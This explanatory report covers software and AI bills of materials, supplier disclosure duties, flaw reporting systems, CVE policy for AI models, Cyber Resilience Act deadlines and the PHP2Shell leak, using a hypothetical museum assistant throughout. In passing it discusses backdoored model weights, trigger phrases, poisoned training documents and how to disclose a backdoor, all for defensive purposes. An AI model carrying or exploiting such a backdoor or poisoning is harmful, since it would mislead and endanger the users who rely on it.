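An SBOM lists the name, version, producer and identifier of each package in a piece of software, and shows which packages contain which others. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from other countries issued the current guidance on what to include, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026. The guidance replaces an American list from 2021 and also covers AI software and online services, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

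An AIBOM also lists the system's models and datasets and describes how developers trained the models. In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA, published 50 "minimum elements" for AI, to be used alongside those for ordinary software. They cover the AIBOM itself, the whole system, its models, datasets and infrastructure, and its security and performance.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that the G7 elements are hard to treat as a minimum because they are voluntary. They also consider some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for organisations to fill in consistently. They would start with basic facts such as each model's name, version, hash, licence, supplier and ancestry.

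The two most common file formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. The museum can use whichever one its vulnerability scanner reads.

### An AIBOM entry for the museum's model

Suppose the museum's small language model is called Docent-3B. A university group fine-tuned it from a company's base model, and the museum compressed the file itself. Part of its entry, using the G7 elements, might look like this:

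| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Docent-3B, version 1.2 |
| Model identifier | Address on the hub, with the exact revision |
| Model producer | University group (fine-tuning), company (base model) |
| Model hash value | One hash for the original file and one for the compressed copy |
| Model description | Answers questions in English, unreliable with dates, derived from the company's base model |
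| Dataset provenance | Fine-tuning: 40,000 public questions and answers. Base model: not disclosed |
| Model licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Vulnerability referencing | Link to the university group's security page |

If someone publishes the hash of a malicious model, the museum can check whether it has that file. This check won't find a problem inherited from the base model, because fine-tuning and compression have changed the hash. For that, the museum needs a record of which models its own was derived from.

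An entry of "not disclosed" is more useful than a blank, which could mean that nobody asked. Friedman and Leiserson want AIBOMs to record such gaps as "known unknowns". They also warn that an AIBOM lists a system's components but doesn't show how the system behaves at a given moment, especially if it connects to outside tools while it runs.

### How complete and accurate the records are

Tools that create SBOMs automatically can miss many dependencies. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested two popular ones, Syft and Trivy. In JavaScript projects, Syft found 44% of the dependencies and Trivy found 33%. In Rust projects, Syft found 100% and Trivy found 84%. If a project had no lockfile, both tools produced an empty SBOM, which an operator could take to mean that the project had no dependencies.

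A longer list of components is not always more accurate. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found that GitHub's tool listed more Python and Java packages than Microsoft's but was less accurate.

Lockfiles help. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that Syft and Trivy made no mistakes on 65 Python lockfiles with 1,997 dependencies. But the researchers took the correct answers from those same lockfiles, so the test shows only that the tools read them correctly. It does not show whether the lockfiles match what is installed on a server.

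The largest study of AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for models is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). It used a free tool from OWASP, a software security foundation, to create AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Every AIBOM got full marks for the required fields, which are worth a fifth of the score and mostly describe the file format.

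The fields that would help an operator judge a model were often empty. About 73% of the AIBOMs gave a licence, 39% named a dataset, 17% mentioned technical limitations and 10% included a safety assessment. Nearly all had an entry in the description field, but only 211 of those entries were meaningful.

The tool may have caused some of these gaps. It found no intended use for any of the models, although many developers state one in the model card, the page that describes a model. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. D'Avino and colleagues had a similar problem in an earlier study, cited in *ES-Trace* (2026). They attributed 99% of their missing fields to information that was either absent from the model card or in a section their tool did not use. Better tools can extract information from those sections, but only developers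 can add what the model card lacks.

A high score also doesn't prove that a model's origins are well documented. Many of the top-scoring models were GGUF copies of well-known models, a kind of file that Liu and Tsai found to be poorly documented.

### Why suppliers withhold training data and ancestry

Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and model ancestry as trade secrets. This information is therefore often missing for the most widely used models. Publishing a list of web sources carries legal risks and could also help an attacker decide where to plant poisoned documents.

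A supplier can publish some evidence without revealing the data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) suggests that an AIBOM identify each dataset by a hash and a version. If researchers later find that a public dataset is poisoned, they can compare its hash with the one in the AIBOM. But if the supplier removed even one document before training, the hashes will differ even if the poisoned documents remain. ETSI recommends that developers record the web address of each page they collect and when they collected it, which would let the supplier check for particular documents.

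Customers can also ask narrower questions, such as whether a model was trained on a certain dataset. Friedman and Leiserson suggest requiring suppliers to keep records good enough to answer them. The supplier can then keep its full list secret, but the customer has to trust the answer or pay for an independent check.

A model's ancestry is harder to hide if anyone can download its weights. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and notes that nobody verifies the parents that uploaders do name. It also mentions at least ten studies in which traces of a parent model survived changes such as fine-tuning, merging or compression. The museum could use a tool that detects such traces to check the ancestry of its small model, but not of the hosted translation model.

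### What suppliers must tell operators, and operators their users

ETSI's standard sets out what developers should tell operators and what operators should tell users.

| Information | Who tells whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security threats the developer cannot resolve | Developer to operator, operator to users | Required |
| Why the operator uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component | Operator to users | Required |
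| How the system uses and stores people's data | Developer to operator, operator to users | Required |
| A planned model update | Operator to users, before the update | Required |
| Security updates | Developer to operator, operator to users | Required |
| Results of the developer's tests | Developer to operator | Recommended |
| Early access to new model versions | Developer to operator | Recommended |

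The museum could put a short notice beside the assistant to tell visitors that it sometimes makes mistakes, that another company translates the questions, and that wheelchair users should check with the front desk that the lifts are working. The notice doesn't need to explain backdoors, and a linked page could give the details.

The standard requires operators to tell users before updating a model, and developers to tell operators about security updates. But no provision clearly requires a developer to announce an ordinary model change in advance. If the translation supplier changes its model without notice, the museum can't warn visitors. A notice period in the contract would close this gap.

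With early access, the museum could run its test questions on the new version before visitors use it, to check whether the translations get worse. A notice would only give the museum time to prepare.

Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and have plans for when they cannot. Such plans matter for models because a developer may know about a weakness but have no reliable way to fix it.

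### Where to report a fault

ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a clear policy on how to report vulnerabilities. For the museum, this could be one page with an email address, the kinds of problems it wants to hear about and how soon it will reply. A "report this answer" button would be easier for visitors. It could attach the question, the answer, the time and the component versions, and warn visitors that the report includes what they typed.

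A visitor who gets the wrong closing time cannot tell whether the mistake came from the calendar tool, the language model or the museum's own table. The museum should therefore accept every report and pass it to the right supplier.

Finding the right supplier contact can be difficult even for specialists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers did not know which reporting options existed or which one applied to their problem. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and whether the user had reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for these details.

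Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send a report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. It would help with flaws that affect many models, which a researcher now has to report to each developer separately. In June 2026 the form was an early demonstration, so there is little evidence yet that it leads to faster fixes.

### Why coordinated disclosure fits models badly

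In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the developer, and they agree on a date to make it public, often within 90 days. The developer prepares a fix and releases it on that date with an explanation. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, which operators can look up to find which versions to replace.

This works well for a flaw in a library like Log4j. But suppose a researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes Docent-3B recommend a fake ticket shop in 30 out of 100 attempts. The university group may try the phrase once, get a normal answer and close the report. If the fault comes from the base model, the company that made it and everyone else who built on it also need to know. The group may have to retrain Docent-3B to remove the fault, and old copies will still remain in use under other names.

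Someone reporting a hosted model's behaviour may have no version number to cite. The behaviour may also disappear after an unannounced update, before the supplier has confirmed the report.

Many specialists think most flaws in AI models don't belong in the CVE catalogue. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE should describe a specific flaw that someone can fix. Hostile inputs can trick almost any model, so an entry for each model would only repeat what everyone knows. NVIDIA compares this to an attack on a database through a badly written website, where the fault lies in the website. It makes a possible exception for weights with a deliberate backdoor, because these are specific files that people can identify and avoid.

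The argument is convincing for general weaknesses, but the database comparison is imperfect because nobody can reliably separate the instructions and data that a language model reads, whereas a web developer can reliably keep a visitor's text separate from database commands. Fixes made in the application may therefore solve only part of the problem. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in who is blamed for their flaws.

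The CVE programme is drafting clearer rules on when AI flaws should get a CVE number, according to minutes of the CVE Board. The draft guide covers unsafe model loading and hidden instructions, among other issues. The working group behind it thinks most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

The CVE Program has little spare capacity. At a forum it held in July, participants described a sharp rise in reports from people using AI to look for software flaws, including many duplicates and false alarms (CVE Program, 2026). The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is meant to help with flaws that AI companies find in software, not flaws in their models.

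Until there is a better system, a useful warning about a downloadable model would list the hashes of the affected files and name the models derived from them. Operators could check these hashes and names against their AI bills of materials (AIBOMs).

### Deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since September, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security. An attack that could put malicious code into the product counts as a severe incident. The deadlines for the first two reports run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem.

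| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how users can protect themselves, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this. The duty covers products that were already on the market.

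A model that simply gives bad answers would probably not trigger these deadlines, because the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A backdoor that attackers were using in a product might well trigger them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Warning users about a flaw also tells attackers that it exists. PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites, had two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The Next Web reports that researchers found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. The flaws set off a worldwide rush to install fixes (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

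The plan was to reveal the critical PHP flaws and release the fixes together, but Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details leaked a day early. Some attackers already knew about the flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out.

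Much of that activity may have been scanning or failed attacks. SC Media UK's October report *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers.

Many operators were not ready to act on the warning. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. With an accurate inventory, they would have known at once whether they ran PHP. PHP can also be hidden inside other products. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Cisco, Fortinet and Red Hat among the companies that published advisories.

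Giving large operators private notice would let them prepare, but each additional person told could leak the details. If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, telling 500 people creates a 39% chance of at least one leak. Keeping quiet for longer also would not have protected anyone from the attackers who already knew.

Before a fix is ready, developers can announce when it will be released and how severe the flaw is, and explain how to check for the affected software. They can also suggest a temporary precaution, such as switching off a feature, if this does not reveal the flaw. Once attackers are using a flaw, the case for telling everyone how to protect themselves is much stronger, even without a fix.

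The same problem is harder when a model has a backdoor. Publishing the trigger lets anyone exploit every copy still in service, and there may never be a fix. A first warning could give the model file's hash and advise operators to stop using the model, while researchers share the trigger privately with the developer and makers of detection tools.

### If the museum's gateway library is compromised

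Suppose attackers publish a malicious version of the museum's gateway library, and the museum installs it before anyone notices. The company that develops the library sells products in the EU, so the Cyber Resilience Act probably applies to it.

| When | Who tells whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| On discovery | The researcher tells the library's developer and PyPI | The affected version, the evidence and how to reach the researcher |
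| Within an hour or so | The developer and PyPI tell all users | Which versions are malicious, when they were available, what they steal and what to do |
| As soon as the museum finds a match | The museum's software developer tells the manager | That the museum installed the version, and that the assistant is now off |
| The same hour | The museum tells its cloud company and translation supplier | Which keys it has cancelled, with a request for records of their recent use |
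| The same day | The museum tells visitors | That the assistant is unavailable and where to find the opening hours |
| Within 24 and 72 hours | The library's developer tells the authorities | The early warning and the fuller notification |
| Normally within 72 hours, if EU data protection law applies | The museum tells the data protection authority | Any breach of personal data that may put people at risk |
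| After the investigation | The museum tells the library's developer, and visitors if it affects them | What the malware did and what the museum has changed |

The developer of an open-source library usually doesn't know who uses it, so the museum shouldn't expect a direct warning. The museum needs to subscribe to the project's security notices and have a scanner compare its SBOM with lists of malicious versions every day. It should also follow a second source, such as PyPI or a national cybersecurity agency, because attackers who control the project's accounts can delete warnings there. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March tried to suppress disclosure this way.

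The museum should cancel the stolen keys before it announces the theft, because the announcement could prompt a thief to use them at once. But if the assistant may have sent visitors to a fake ticket shop, the museum should warn them immediately, even if it does not yet know how the link got there. Visitors who have already paid need to know which website to report to their bank.
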